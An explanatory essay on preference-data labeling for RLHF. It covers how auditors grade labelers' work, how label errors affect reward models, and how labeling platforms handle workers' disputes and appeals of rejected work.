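# Should preference data labelers be able to contest quality judgments about their work?

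## How preference labels are collected and graded

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment that one answer from an AI system is better than another. Companies that build chatbots buy these labels in bulk and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Those scores then guide the chatbot's training. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who make the labels, called labelers, often work as contractors for data vendors, which grade their work. An auditor (also called a reviewer, QA or quality manager) or an automatic check marks a label as right, wrong or below standard. This quality verdict can affect the labeler's pay and next assignments, and whether the label goes into the training data.

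Auditors make mistakes too, which is why someone might want labelers to be able to contest an auditor's judgment. Whether this would be fairer to the workers and whether it would improve the reward data are separate questions, and evidence on one doesn't settle the other. A vendor could return withheld pay to hundreds of people without changing a single label in the dataset, or improve the dataset while leaving the workers no better off.

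### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

Companies publish little about how they collect preference data. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts collection among the method's most opaque parts. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the fuller public accounts. It describes 40,476 comparisons that the chipmaker Nvidia released for anyone to use. More than 6,400 labelers took part, managed by two vendors. Scale AI managed those on general, science and coding tasks, and Translated managed those on multilingual tasks.

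Suppose researchers take a user's request for a short Python function from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and have two different models answer it. Answer 1 works but has no comments explaining the code, while answer 2 is easy to read but crashes on an empty list. A labeler with software engineering experience sees the prompt and both answers, and may search the web but may not ask a language model for help. The labeler rates the pair on a six-step scale from −3 (answer 1 is much better) to +3 (answer 2 is much better), with no zero, or marks that neither answer is valid. In this case the labeler picks −2 and adds a reason of 10 to 50 words, explaining that being easy to read doesn't make up for the crash.

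Two to four other labelers judge the same pair independently. Wang and colleagues discard the pair if any of them marked it as having no valid answer. Otherwise they keep the three scores closest together, drop the pair if those three differ by more than two points, and round the average. If five labelers gave −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, they would keep −2, −2 and −1 and record a preference of −2. This would discard the scores of the two labelers who preferred the readable answer, though no auditor had found them wrong.

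The label now goes to the reward model. The usual training recipe, which Lambert derives step by step, rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Give every answer a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A's chance of being chosen depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A leads by one point, and 95% if A leads by three. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over the dataset.

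The formula has no way to mark a label as doubtful. If a labeler clicks the wrong side, training pushes the two scores in the wrong direction, and the push is strongest where the model already had the order right. When the better answer scores two points higher, a correct label pushes on the gap with a weight of 0.12 and a reversed label with a weight of 0.88. Labels are therefore worth checking before training, but it is hard to know what to check them against because, as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

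### What each way of grading treats as the truth

*Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, in a short survey of quality control for preference data, that true labels often do not exist. Every grading method therefore uses a substitute for them.

A senior labeler can also review the labels. HumanSignal's *How to Review Tasks in Label Studio*, a guide to a widely sold annotation tool, asks reviewers to evaluate each task as if they were labeling it from scratch, and then to accept, fix or reject it, preferably with a comment. The reviewer's reading of the project's guidelines is treated as the correct answer, so a reviewer who thinks the guidelines put readability first would mark the −2 on the Python pair as an error. HumanSignal acknowledges that readings differ. If a prompt asks for "a handful of ideas", reviewers will count a handful differently and grade similar work inconsistently until a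 team lead makes a ruling. If a project has only one layer of review, a reviewer's mistake goes straight into production. Some projects use more review. For *HelpSteer* (2023), an earlier Nvidia dataset, Scale AI gave each annotation at least two human reviews in addition to automated checks.

Vendors test labelers by mixing gold questions, which are tasks with an answer fixed in advance, into their normal work. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes such a system for people who transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 recordings includes three hidden test items that doctors, administrators or a senior annotator have already done, and the system scores the newcomer against a frozen copy of their answers. The system treats these answers as correct, which is reliable for checking whether a caller said "measles" or "malaria". For a preference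 pair, though, the fixed answer is an earlier person's preference, so a gold question measures whether the labeler shares it. Gold questions should work best on lopsided pairs that nobody would argue about, but those pairs reveal the least about how a labeler handles close ones.

Grading labelers by their agreement with each other treats the majority answer as correct. Toloka, a platform for small paid online tasks, explains in its *Majority vote* documentation that if three of five people doing the same task choose the same answer, that indirectly confirms the answer is correct. Toloka also tells customers not to use the method where no correct answer exists, as with "Which image do you like best?" Many preference labels closely resemble that example, so the method may suit them poorly. Khan raises a different objection, that labelers can agree on a wrong answer, as when three people mishear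 a muffled word the same way.

Agreement figures for finished datasets can also reflect how the data was filtered. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They credit this partly to having removed outlying scores and contested pairs, so it is hard to tell from the figure how often labelers agreed before the filtering.

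In the newest way of grading, a language model checks labels against the written guidelines as it interprets them. According to Scale AI's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* (2026), AI agents now check each annotation against the project's quality rules, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Toloka's *LLM QA* describes a similar system, in which a separate agent judges each quality criterion as Pass, Fail or "Unable to verify". The agent returns "Unable to verify" when a link is broken or the guidelines leave room for interpretation.

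Toloka tested its automated checker against senior reviewers' verdicts on more than 300 real submissions, chosen to include many borderline ones. The checker's Fail verdicts had a precision of 75.6%, meaning the senior reviewers disagreed with roughly one in four. The share of disputed Fails may well be lower on everyday work. Toloka accepts these errors because it considers letting bad work through worse than sending good work to a human for a second look. That is reasonable if the human looks before the verdict takes effect. The test also treated the senior reviewers' verdicts as correct, so it would count any habitual error of theirs as a correct answer.

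### A layered check

Larger projects combine these methods. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives an unusually detailed account of how a Peking University project did this while training a model to be both helpful and harmless. The project's data vendor began with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answer keys at least 90% of the time. After a labeler finished a batch, the vendor's quality team reviewed it against standards the researchers had written. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the sample. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

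Dai and colleagues did not require full agreement because they thought it was neither achievable nor affordable, and because it risked introducing the research team's own biases into the data. The two-person rule gives modest protection against one researcher's errors. But the research team decides what counts as correct at every layer, and the published procedure has no step where a labeler can respond to a judgment of their work. Labelers could ask about ambiguities while they worked, and the vendor's quality team collected these questions and took them to meetings with the researchers, sometimes daily.

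### How single verdicts add up to exclusion

A worker whose task is rejected on Toloka is not paid for it and cannot redo it. Quality judgments can also affect later pay and projects. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* recommends paying highly skilled workers more, with skill measured by, for example, gold questions. Scale AI uses contributors' past work on Outlier, its labeling platform, to decide which projects to offer them next, and gives consistently strong contributors priority projects and better support.

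Accumulated rejections can get a worker banned. An example in Toloka's documentation from August 2023 shows a customer how to block a worker from a project for ten days after rejecting more than 40% of the worker's ten most recent tasks. The rule applies from the tenth task onward, and five rejections in ten trigger it. The customer can change all these numbers, and the example is not specific to preference labels. A companion example blocks workers who score below 75% on gold questions.

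A rule triggered by five rejections in a labeler's last ten tasks is sensitive to mistaken verdicts. If a labeler deserves rejection on two tasks in ten and the verdicts are independent, the chance of five or more rejections in a given set of ten is about 3%. If the auditor also wrongly rejects one more task in ten, on average, the chance rises to about 15%. The labeler faces that risk repeatedly, because the window moves forward with every task. Reversing a single rejection can also change the outcome, since four rejections are not enough to trigger the rule.

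Banned workers' answers stay in Toloka's database and may reach the final dataset unless the customer pays to have the tasks redone. A vendor can therefore exclude a good labeler and keep the bad labels, or the reverse.

### Four degrees of contesting

"Letting labelers contest" can mean several things, and platforms use the words loosely.

At a minimum, a labeler can be given a reason for a quality judgment. On Toloka, a customer can attach an explanation to a rejection, and the worker will see it. For a ban under the 40% rule, only the customer can see the reason field, so a worker might know why each task was rejected but never learn why they lost access to the project.

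In April 2025, Scale AI's *Outlier Updates to Empower Contributors* (2025) announced a pilot in which contributors could request further explanation of the feedback on their tasks. In two-way feedback like this, the labeler can ask questions or reply, whether or not the verdict can change.

In a dispute, the labeler asks the original auditor to reconsider. Toloka, for example, lets workers challenge a rejection with the customer who made it. A dispute can only have an effect if the verdict is reversible. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, lets customers undo a rejection within 30 days.

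An appeal goes to an adjudicator, a person or panel other than the original auditor, who decides whether the verdict stands. Wang and colleagues write that Translated has documented processes for appealing "bad reviews and ratings", but they don't describe who decides, so these may be appeals in the strict sense or disputes. HumanSignal's guide mentions projects in which a second reviewer casts the deciding vote when the annotator and the first reviewer disagree. The second reviewer is acting as an adjudicator, but the guide doesn't specify whether the annotator can ask for the vote.

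### How contesting could change the reward data

There are five plausible routes from a labeler's objection to better reward data, and they do not all need the same degree of contesting.

1. Corrected labels. If an auditor wrongly discards or "fixes" the −2 on the Python pair, a successful dispute or appeal puts it back. This works only where the verdict decided the label's fate in the first place, and only if the answer comes in time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, while Toloka allows customers up to 21 days for the initial review alone.

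2. Clearer guidelines. Ten labelers objecting to the same verdict may have found a hole in the instructions, like HumanSignal's "handful". One ruling can then improve thousands of later labels, including those of people who never complained. The meetings in the Safe RLHF project served this purpose without any formal right to contest.

3. More careful auditors. An auditor who expects to have to explain a verdict may read the task more closely before giving it. The same expectation could also make auditors timid, and inclined to pass weak work to avoid an argument.

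4. Labeler learning. Khan's reviewers return flawed work with comments, and the annotator makes the correction, on the theory that people stop making mistakes they have had to repair themselves. Reasons alone might be enough for this. But a labeler learns just as readily from a wrong verdict, and being able to question it is some protection against learning the wrong rule.

5. Who stays in the workforce. AWS warns its customers that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating" and avoid those they believe reject work unfairly. If the careful labelers have the most choice of where to work, unfair verdicts drive them out first, and a credible appeal might keep them. It might equally keep people who are better at arguing than at labeling.

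## How often preference labels are wrong, and what that does to a reward model

Letting labelers appeal can improve the data only if auditors get some verdicts wrong and correcting those verdicts changes what the reward model learns. Both conditions are hard to check for preferences, because two people can read the same pair of responses carefully and still prefer different ones.

### When an auditor can overrule a labeler

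Whether a label can be wrong depends on the labeler's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles. In the extension role, labelers apply the system designers' judgments to cases the designers have no time to decide themselves. In the evidence role, they provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. In the authority role, they have some standing to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population.

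If labelers are extending the designers' views, the designers can overrule them at will. Auditors at a data vendor have less authority, because they are usually not the designers and are also guessing what the designers would say. If the auditor of the Python pair thinks readability comes first and the labeler doesn't, neither opinion settles the matter. The written guidelines might, but if they don't, someone has to ask the designers, and an appeal would be a way to get the question to them.

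If labelers are giving evidence about facts, whoever has the better evidence should win a dispute. Answer 2 crashes on an empty list, so an auditor who runs the code can correct a labeler who didn't, and a labeler who ran it can correct an auditor who only skimmed it. When labelers are giving evidence about what a community prefers, their labels are more like poll responses. An auditor can throw out a response from someone who didn't read the question, but preferring a different answer doesn't refute a careful response.

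Auditors are most restricted when labelers have authority. Coyne compares labelers with this role to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer, so an auditor who changed a label because they disagreed with the judgment would be altering a vote. Few commercial projects are likely to qualify, since Coyne thinks this authority requires a random or representative group of labelers and probably the company's consent.

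The three roles also call for different quality checks. Coyne thinks gold questions written by the designers belong with extension. Agreement between labelers is a sensible test for extension and for facts, but not where labelers report a population's varied tastes or exercise authority. Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the Python pair, a form could ask whether each answer runs and, separately, which one the labeler prefers. An auditor could mark the labeler's response to the first question wrong but would have no grounds for marking the second wrong. A single score from −3 to +3 combines the two, so an adjudicator would have to work out which one the labeler and the auditor disagree about.

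### How much labelers disagree, and why

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 computer science students relabel 720 items from Anthropic's public preference dataset, with two students on each item. The students had an hour of training and deliberately general instructions, and could choose either answer or say they had no preference. The two students gave the same label on 59% of items and picked opposite answers on 19%. Their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was 0.40.

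The same students also rated each answer separately, at a different time, on a scale from 1 to 5. Dsouza and Kovatchev converted those ratings into preferences, which matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time and reversed it 12% of the time. Few items were ambiguous in both formats. The question format seems to have mattered more than which pair of answers the students were judging.

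HumanSignal advises auditors to label each task from scratch. On data like these, an auditor who did that and counted every mismatch as an error would fault about four labels in ten, even if everyone had been careful.

Commercial guidelines are usually more specific than the students' instructions, and better instructions help. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is a test set for reward models that handle images, with three annotators judging each item. In pilot rounds, some annotators flagged details that couldn't be determined from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to focus on major errors and omissions. Unanimous agreement on whether an answer was correct rose from 0.61 to 0.75, and agreement on which answer was better rose from 0.63 to 0.75.

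The rise in agreement suggests that the instructions caused about a third of the split decisions on correctness. It doesn't show that the judgments became more accurate, because people agree more easily on a narrower question.

Much of the remaining disagreement looks like taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labelers each, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five labelers each. Labelers disagreed about the better answer on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone was indifferent or nearly so. Kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Nvidia's 0.89 for its later dataset isn't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues kept the contested pairs.

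The researchers then read samples of the contested pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an AI answer | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers pairs where an AI answer contained an error that labelers may have missed or weighed differently, so it doesn't give the share of contested labels that are mistakes. The other rows could also include mistakes, because the researchers inferred causes from the pairs without asking the labelers, and a careless click on a pair with one long and one short answer would look like a difference in taste. Still, if most disagreements come from taste and unclear prompts, an auditor who treats the minority view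 as an error will often penalize someone who did the job properly.

Some pairs have no right label. In a sample of unreliable items from Anthropic's dataset, *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024) attributed 39% of the problems to harmful suggestions in both answers, 36% to misinformation in both, and 25% to labelers using different criteria. When both answers are harmful, dropping the pair would be more useful than a long argument between an auditor and a labeler over which is better.

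Automatic estimates vary too much to settle how often preference labels are wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran the error-detection software Cleanlab on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's dataset and 48% in SHP, which uses responses from Reddit. A flag marks only a suspected error, and it is hard to believe that nearly half the labels in any dataset are mistakes in the ordinary sense.

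### Mistakes by auditors and in answer keys

There are few direct measurements of how often auditors misjudge preference labels, but there is a statistical reason to expect mistakes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking labelers against an expert works poorly for preferences because careful people legitimately differ. In the paper's model, a careful labeler's choice is like a random draw from the population's preferences, while a careless labeler picks either response with equal probability.

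Suppose each careful person, including the expert, has a 70% chance of choosing answer 1. The expert and a careful labeler will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the expert and a coin-flipper will agree 50% of the time. An auditor would have to check about 240 such pairs to have an 80% chance of catching the coin-flipper while wrongly accusing only 5% of careful labelers. If the chance of choosing answer 1 were 95%, eight pairs would be enough. When auditors judge labelers on only a few close pairs, the results therefore depend mostly on luck.

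Liu and colleagues propose checking whether labelers are consistent with themselves instead. This avoids penalizing labelers whose tastes are unusual but stable, but it would also pass someone who misreads the guidelines the same way every time. The students matched their own earlier judgments 60% of the time, which suggests that even careful people could look inconsistent if the format changes.

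Checking final answers against a key can also miss flawed reasoning. For its math and knowledge questions, Multimodal RewardBench started with AI answers whose final result matched the official key. Experts then read the reasoning, and Yasunaga and colleagues discarded 40% of the samples because the reasoning was flawed.

Search benchmarks allow a more direct test of official labels, although relevance to a query differs from preference between AI answers. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, had 46 people grade 2,268 documents without seeing the benchmark's official labels. Given one document that the graders found useful and one they didn't, the official labels ranked the useful one higher with a probability of 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. The sample leaned toward hard cases, so the labels probably do better in general. Part of the problem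 is that such benchmarks treat unlabeled documents as irrelevant, so a document scored as irrelevant may never have been checked.

UltraFeedback, a popular dataset labeled by a language model, had a scoring bug, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that manual inspection uncovered the bug months after the dataset's release.

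### What random errors do to a reward model

Reward models tolerate random errors surprisingly well, and the Bradley-Terry formula shows why. Let $p$ be the share of careful people who prefer answer A, and let $e$ be the chance that an accident flips a label. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

$$p' = e(1-p) + (1-e)p = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

If most people prefer one answer and fewer than half the labels flip, most labels will still favor that answer. The reward model therefore still scores it higher, but by a smaller margin. With no flips, an answer that 95% of people prefer leads by about three points. The lead falls to 1.8 points when 10% of labels flip and to 0.8 when 30% do.

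Experiments largely follow this pattern. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) flipped labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models lost little accuracy until 30 to 40% of labels were wrong. At 30%, they kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Their confidence drifted toward 50%, as the formula predicts.

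Wu did something similar with about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset and two models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Flipping 10% of labels cost less than one percentage point of accuracy, a change that would be easy to miss. But the average score gap between the chosen and rejected answers halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the small model, and 33% for the large one. (For small gaps, the formula predicts 25%.)

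*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced preference labels with random ones and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a public benchmark. A random label is right about half the time, so replacing half the labels leaves roughly a quarter of them wrong. The table shows the results by the share of labels that are wrong rather than the share replaced.

| Labels pointing the wrong way | Source | Effect on accuracy |
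|---|---|---|
| 10% | Wu | Falls by 0.9 percentage points |
| About 25% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Falls from 0.84 to 0.76 |
| 30% | Shen and colleagues | 79–95% of peak accuracy remains |
| 50% | Wu | Falls to chance |
| About 50% | *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Falls to 0.53, near chance |

In Wu's and Shen's experiments, "0% flipped" means the public dataset as released, so the added flips come on top of whatever errors it already had.

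A smaller score gap matters because developers use the scores to choose between answers. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selected the one each reward model scored highest. The more labels Wu had flipped, the smaller the improvement over picking at random, and at 50% it disappeared. The corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on unflipped labels, so the test measures departure from that model, not whether people would like the answers less.

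This gives a vendor a decent argument against appeals. If mistaken verdicts are random, the vendor could ignore them and buy more labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) supports this view. In a simulation with 300,000 comparisons, noise changed 33.6% of the labels, but performance followed much the same trend as without noise. The theory behind the experiment predicts that the trend will appear only with more comparisons, and the paper suggests that the same is true in practice, because averaging out the noise takes additional samples.

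Making up for wrong labels by collecting more can be expensive. For close pairs, a label that is wrong with probability $e$ carries about $(1-2e)^2$ times the information of a perfect one. Matching a clean dataset takes about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong, and about six times as many when 30% are wrong. Cutting the error rate from 12% to 10% would be worth roughly as much as buying 11% more labels, though a vendor with cheap labelers and expensive adjudicators might reasonably prefer to buy the extra labels.

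### Discarding a label is safer than "fixing" it

An auditor who rejects a label can discard it or reverse it. If the label was correct, discarding it loses a good label, and reversing it also adds a bad one.

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared these treatments while testing 13 automatic cleaning methods. The most successful method flagged a label when most of six existing reward models gave the rejected answer the higher score. The researchers then trained a language model directly on the cleaned preference labels, without a reward model in the training step, and used a separate reward model to score its answers.

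| Average score | No cleaning | Flagged labels removed | Flagged labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dataset | 6.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 5.5 |

Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 items and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, which reversing the label couldn't fix. Some of the flagged labels were correct.

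*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), however, got a better reward model by reversing the 20% of labels with the weakest measured preference. Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing the 30% with the smallest score gaps, but left it largely intact by reversing the 30% with the largest gaps. These results are hard to reconcile, but perhaps the weakest fifth in the earlier work consisted mostly of real mistakes, while Wu's larger group included many close calls that labelers had got right.

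This suggests that a labeler's appeal matters more to the data when the auditor has reversed the label than when the auditor has only discarded it. It also suggests that when an adjudicator can't tell who is right, dropping the pair is a better default than keeping the auditor's label.

### Errors that point the same way

The argument for buying more labels depends on errors being independent. Suppose five labelers each get 20% of pairs wrong, at random. A majority vote will be wrong on about 6% of pairs. Now suppose all five follow the same mistaken rule, which gives the wrong answer on 20% of pairs. The vote will be wrong on 20%, and adding a thousand more labelers who follow the rule won't help. Agreement will also look better, because two labelers who share the rule agree on every pair, while two with independent errors agree on only 68%.

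In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider how stress might affect labelers' judgments. If stress pushes judgments in random directions, the effects should fade as the dataset grows. If it pushes many people's judgments in the same direction, the bias can survive averaging and pass into the reward model, and agreement checks may not remove it. This is a hypothesis, and the paper includes a plan for testing it but no measurements of labelers. The statistical reasoning still applies to any shared cause of error.

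In the formula, a mistaken rule acts like a flip rate of 100% on the pairs it covers. The reward model then learns to score the better answer three points below the worse one instead of three points above it.

Some evidence suggests that reward models pick up habits that labelers share. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking and Blunsom, 2023) found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors people noticed, and gave preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes models disproportionately more assertive. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined surface features such as length, structure and jargon, which correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people. The models were therefore rewarding features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

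A consistent error isn't necessarily harmful. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a systematic shift in the ratings left RewardBench accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 without noise. This is probably because a shift along the rating scale mostly changes how strongly a label favors an answer and seldom changes which answer it favors. An auditor who has the order of priorities backwards is therefore a bigger problem than one who insists on "much better" where labelers wrote "better".

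### How an auditor's mistaken rule spreads

Suppose an auditor wrongly believes that the guidelines put readability ahead of working code. The two conflict in 10% of pairs, and the auditor reviews one label in ten, reversing those that break the imagined rule. So far the mistake has changed at most 1% of the labels in the dataset.

But the labelers watch their ratings. After a few rejections they work out that the auditor wants the readable answer, and they start choosing it whatever they think of it. The mistake now affects close to 10% of the dataset, mostly in labels the auditor never sees. Rejections fall and agreement rises, so the project seems to be improving. If the same auditor writes the gold questions, labelers will pass those too.

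This argument is based on incentives, not on a measured effect. The size of any effect would depend on how closely pay follows the verdicts and how easily labelers can guess the rule. Some labelers would presumably stick to their own judgment, and a vendor that rotates its auditors would make the rule harder to guess.

Labelers might also come to believe the rule. Wu asked 50 people to compare AI answers, then sometimes presented the answer they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. In 91% of 200 such swaps, participants wrote a justification without mentioning that anything was wrong. About 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, so those who said nothing hadn't always been fooled. In earlier experiments with photographs of faces, which Wu cites, swaps also influenced people's later choices. Unlike Wu's swaps, an auditor's correction is made openly, but the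 result is still a reason for caution about relying on labelers to notice changes to their own work.

Contesting could interrupt this process, because the labelers who get the first rejections may be the only people who notice that the rule is wrong. Overturning one verdict would restore only one label, so someone would also have to correct the auditor and tell the other labelers before the rule spreads. This would preferably happen within the first few batches, because labelers who have adapted to the rule get fewer rejections and have less reason to complain.

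## What labeling platforms let workers dispute, and what workers report

An objection can stop an auditor's mistaken rule only if the labeler has somewhere to send it and someone answers before the rule spreads. Platforms differ widely on both. Some of the most detailed public rules come from related work, such as surveys, transcription and sports statistics. These rules mostly cover pay and account standing, and seldom cover whether the platform restores a worker's original answer to the dataset after a successful dispute.

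### Asking for a reason

In 2025, Scale AI piloted two-way feedback on Outlier, aiming to bring clarity to what it called its "peer-to-peer reviewing process". The phrase suggests that many auditors are also contributors, so a labeler who questions a verdict may be disagreeing with someone about as experienced. Scale AI didn't say that questioning a verdict could change it, and it is unclear whether the feature continued after the pilot.

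For other problems, Outlier's contributors started with a chatbot, which passed anything that needed investigation to a human. Giving top contributors better support is a sensible way to keep them, but labelers whose ratings have just dropped probably have the most questions.

The reason a worker gets for a rejection isn't always informative. On Toloka, customers who run a pool of tasks as an exam can have the platform reject everything still unreviewed at the deadline and show the workers a reason written in advance. Nobody has looked at the work, so the reason can't describe what is wrong with it. Toloka also advises customers to explain their acceptance criteria in the instructions, which it expects to improve results and reduce appeals. If that's right, some appeals are partly the result of bad instructions.

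### Asking for a different verdict

On several platforms, whoever judged the work also decides the worker's challenge. Toloka lets workers appeal a rejection, but the customer who rejected the work decides the appeal. Yandex's *See the result* describes nearly the same procedure for Yandex Tasks, a similar marketplace, as does CloudResearch's *My Submission Was Rejected. What Can I Do?* for Connect, a marketplace for research participants. On Mechanical Turk, workers can assemble a case with a tool from TurkerView, an independent site where they also review tasks. TalaTask, whose workers record events in sports matches, describes its procedure in a help page called *Disputes*.

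Some other platforms decide disputes themselves. Prolific, which recruits people for research studies, rules on contested rejections. TimeWalls, a site for small paid tasks, describes a two-stage process in *Dispute a Task Rejection*. The advertiser responds first, then the site's staff make the final decision.

| Platform | Who decides | Time limits | What the worker provides |
|---|---|---|---|
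| Toloka | The customer | 7 days to file, 14 to reply | A short explanation for each task |
| Yandex Tasks | The customer | 3 days to file, 14 to reply | A short explanation for each task |
| CloudResearch Connect | The researcher | None given | A message to the researcher |
| Mechanical Turk, with TurkerView | The customer | 30 days to undo a rejection | An explanation, up to two images and a video link |
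| TalaTask | The original QA analyst | Usually settled in 1–2 days | A detailed explanation for each entry |
| Prolific | Prolific | None given | A request through a chatbot |
| TimeWalls | The advertiser, then staff | 7 days for the advertiser to reply | A clear explanation |

HumanSignal manages contractors as well as selling annotation software, and its policy is closer to preference labeling than most of these. The policy, *Removal, disputes & appeals*, lets contractors formally appeal quality decisions, task rejections and actions against their accounts. Including quality decisions matters because a labeler can lose standing through poor ratings without having a task rejected.

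On Toloka, up to 42 days can pass between a worker submitting a task and the customer answering an objection about it. The customer has 21 days to review the task, the worker then has seven days to object, and the customer has 14 more to reply. That is as long as the six-week contract that Lambert calls typical, so a worker who objects to a verdict on the first day's work might not hear back until the last day of the project. Toloka recommends a review period of no more than 14 days, because workers avoid tasks with longer ones, but the process can still take five weeks. Workers who send another message to ask for a faster answer wait longer, because the message moves them to the end of the queue.

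Customers on Yandex Tasks may also leave a dispute unanswered if they decide to uphold the rejection. A worker who hears nothing for two weeks can't tell whether the customer considered the explanation or never opened it. On TimeWalls, by contrast, a dispute goes to staff automatically if the advertiser doesn't respond within seven days. A labeling vendor could easily adopt this rule, which would prevent a rejection from standing just because an auditor was too busy to respond.

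### What counts as evidence

TurkerView built its dispute tool on the view that most rejections come from simple misunderstandings, such as when a customer underestimates how long a task takes or the survey software fails. TurkerView bases this view on experience, including hundreds of cases in which it helped workers, but has not published a count by cause. The tool suits these problems because a screenshot of the final page is good evidence that someone finished a survey. The tool also generates the file a customer needs to reverse a rejection, since customers who accept that they were wrong may not know how.

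Screenshots are less useful for disputes about preferences. A screenshot of the Python comparison would show that the labeler chose answer 1, which the auditor already knows. A screenshot of answer 2 crashing on an empty list would be evidence, but a labeler who found one poem better than another has nothing similar to attach and can at most point to a line in the guidelines.

TurkerView doesn't mediate disputes, partly because it usually can't see the work the customer received. It lets workers share a case with an outside party, such as the ethics board that oversees a university researcher, but commercial labeling projects usually have no such board.

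TalaTask has the most precise procedure. A QA analyst edits the entries that look wrong and sends them back, and the worker accepts or disputes each edit. To dispute one, the worker must explain in detail why the original was right, restore it in the software, and record the change in a spreadsheet. The analyst who made the edit then accepts the original or keeps the correction, and the worker's pay depends on the final version.

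*Disputes* also lists differences that workers and analysts shouldn't treat as mistakes. A start or end time can be off by up to 10 seconds, or one second for a ruck (a contest for the ball in rugby), and the distance of a kick by up to 15 meters. A preference project could similarly allow a one-step difference on the scale from −3 to +3, as long as both people prefer the same answer. This would prevent many pointless disputes at little risk to the reward model, since changes in the strength of a preference seem to do much less harm than reversals.

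The procedure would carry over less well in other respects. Rewatching the footage will probably show which of two people arguing about a kick is wrong, but if they are arguing about whether an answer is too long, rereading it may only confirm what each of them thought.

### Paying the worker and restoring the answer

A worker who successfully disputes a rejection on Prolific gets paid, and the rejection no longer counts against them. But Prolific records the submission as "returned" and doesn't promise that the researcher will use the answer, so the dataset may be unchanged. If Prolific upholds the rejection, the worker may not hear about it, and can only get another review by providing new evidence.

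Prolific also checks rejections against its own policy, which is different from redoing the task. An adjudicator of preference labels could similarly check whether the auditor cited a guideline that applies. That would be much quicker than judging the two AI answers again and would catch an auditor who had invented a rule, but it wouldn't establish which answer is better.

On Toloka, a successful challenge may not show which individual labels are good, because customers can only accept or reject a whole page of responses. If two of the ten comparisons on a page are wrong, the customer has to pay for all ten or none. A worker might deserve to win the dispute because the other eight were good, but putting the page back into the dataset would also restore the two bad labels. TalaTask avoids this by settling each entry separately.

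Unlike Toloka and Yandex Tasks, CloudResearch lets the researcher give a worker another attempt at the project. This could improve the data even when the rejection was correct, although a worker redoing a preference label might just choose the answer they think the auditor wants. CloudResearch otherwise stays out of disputes, saying it isn't a party to the transaction, even though rejections lower a worker's quality score on its platform.

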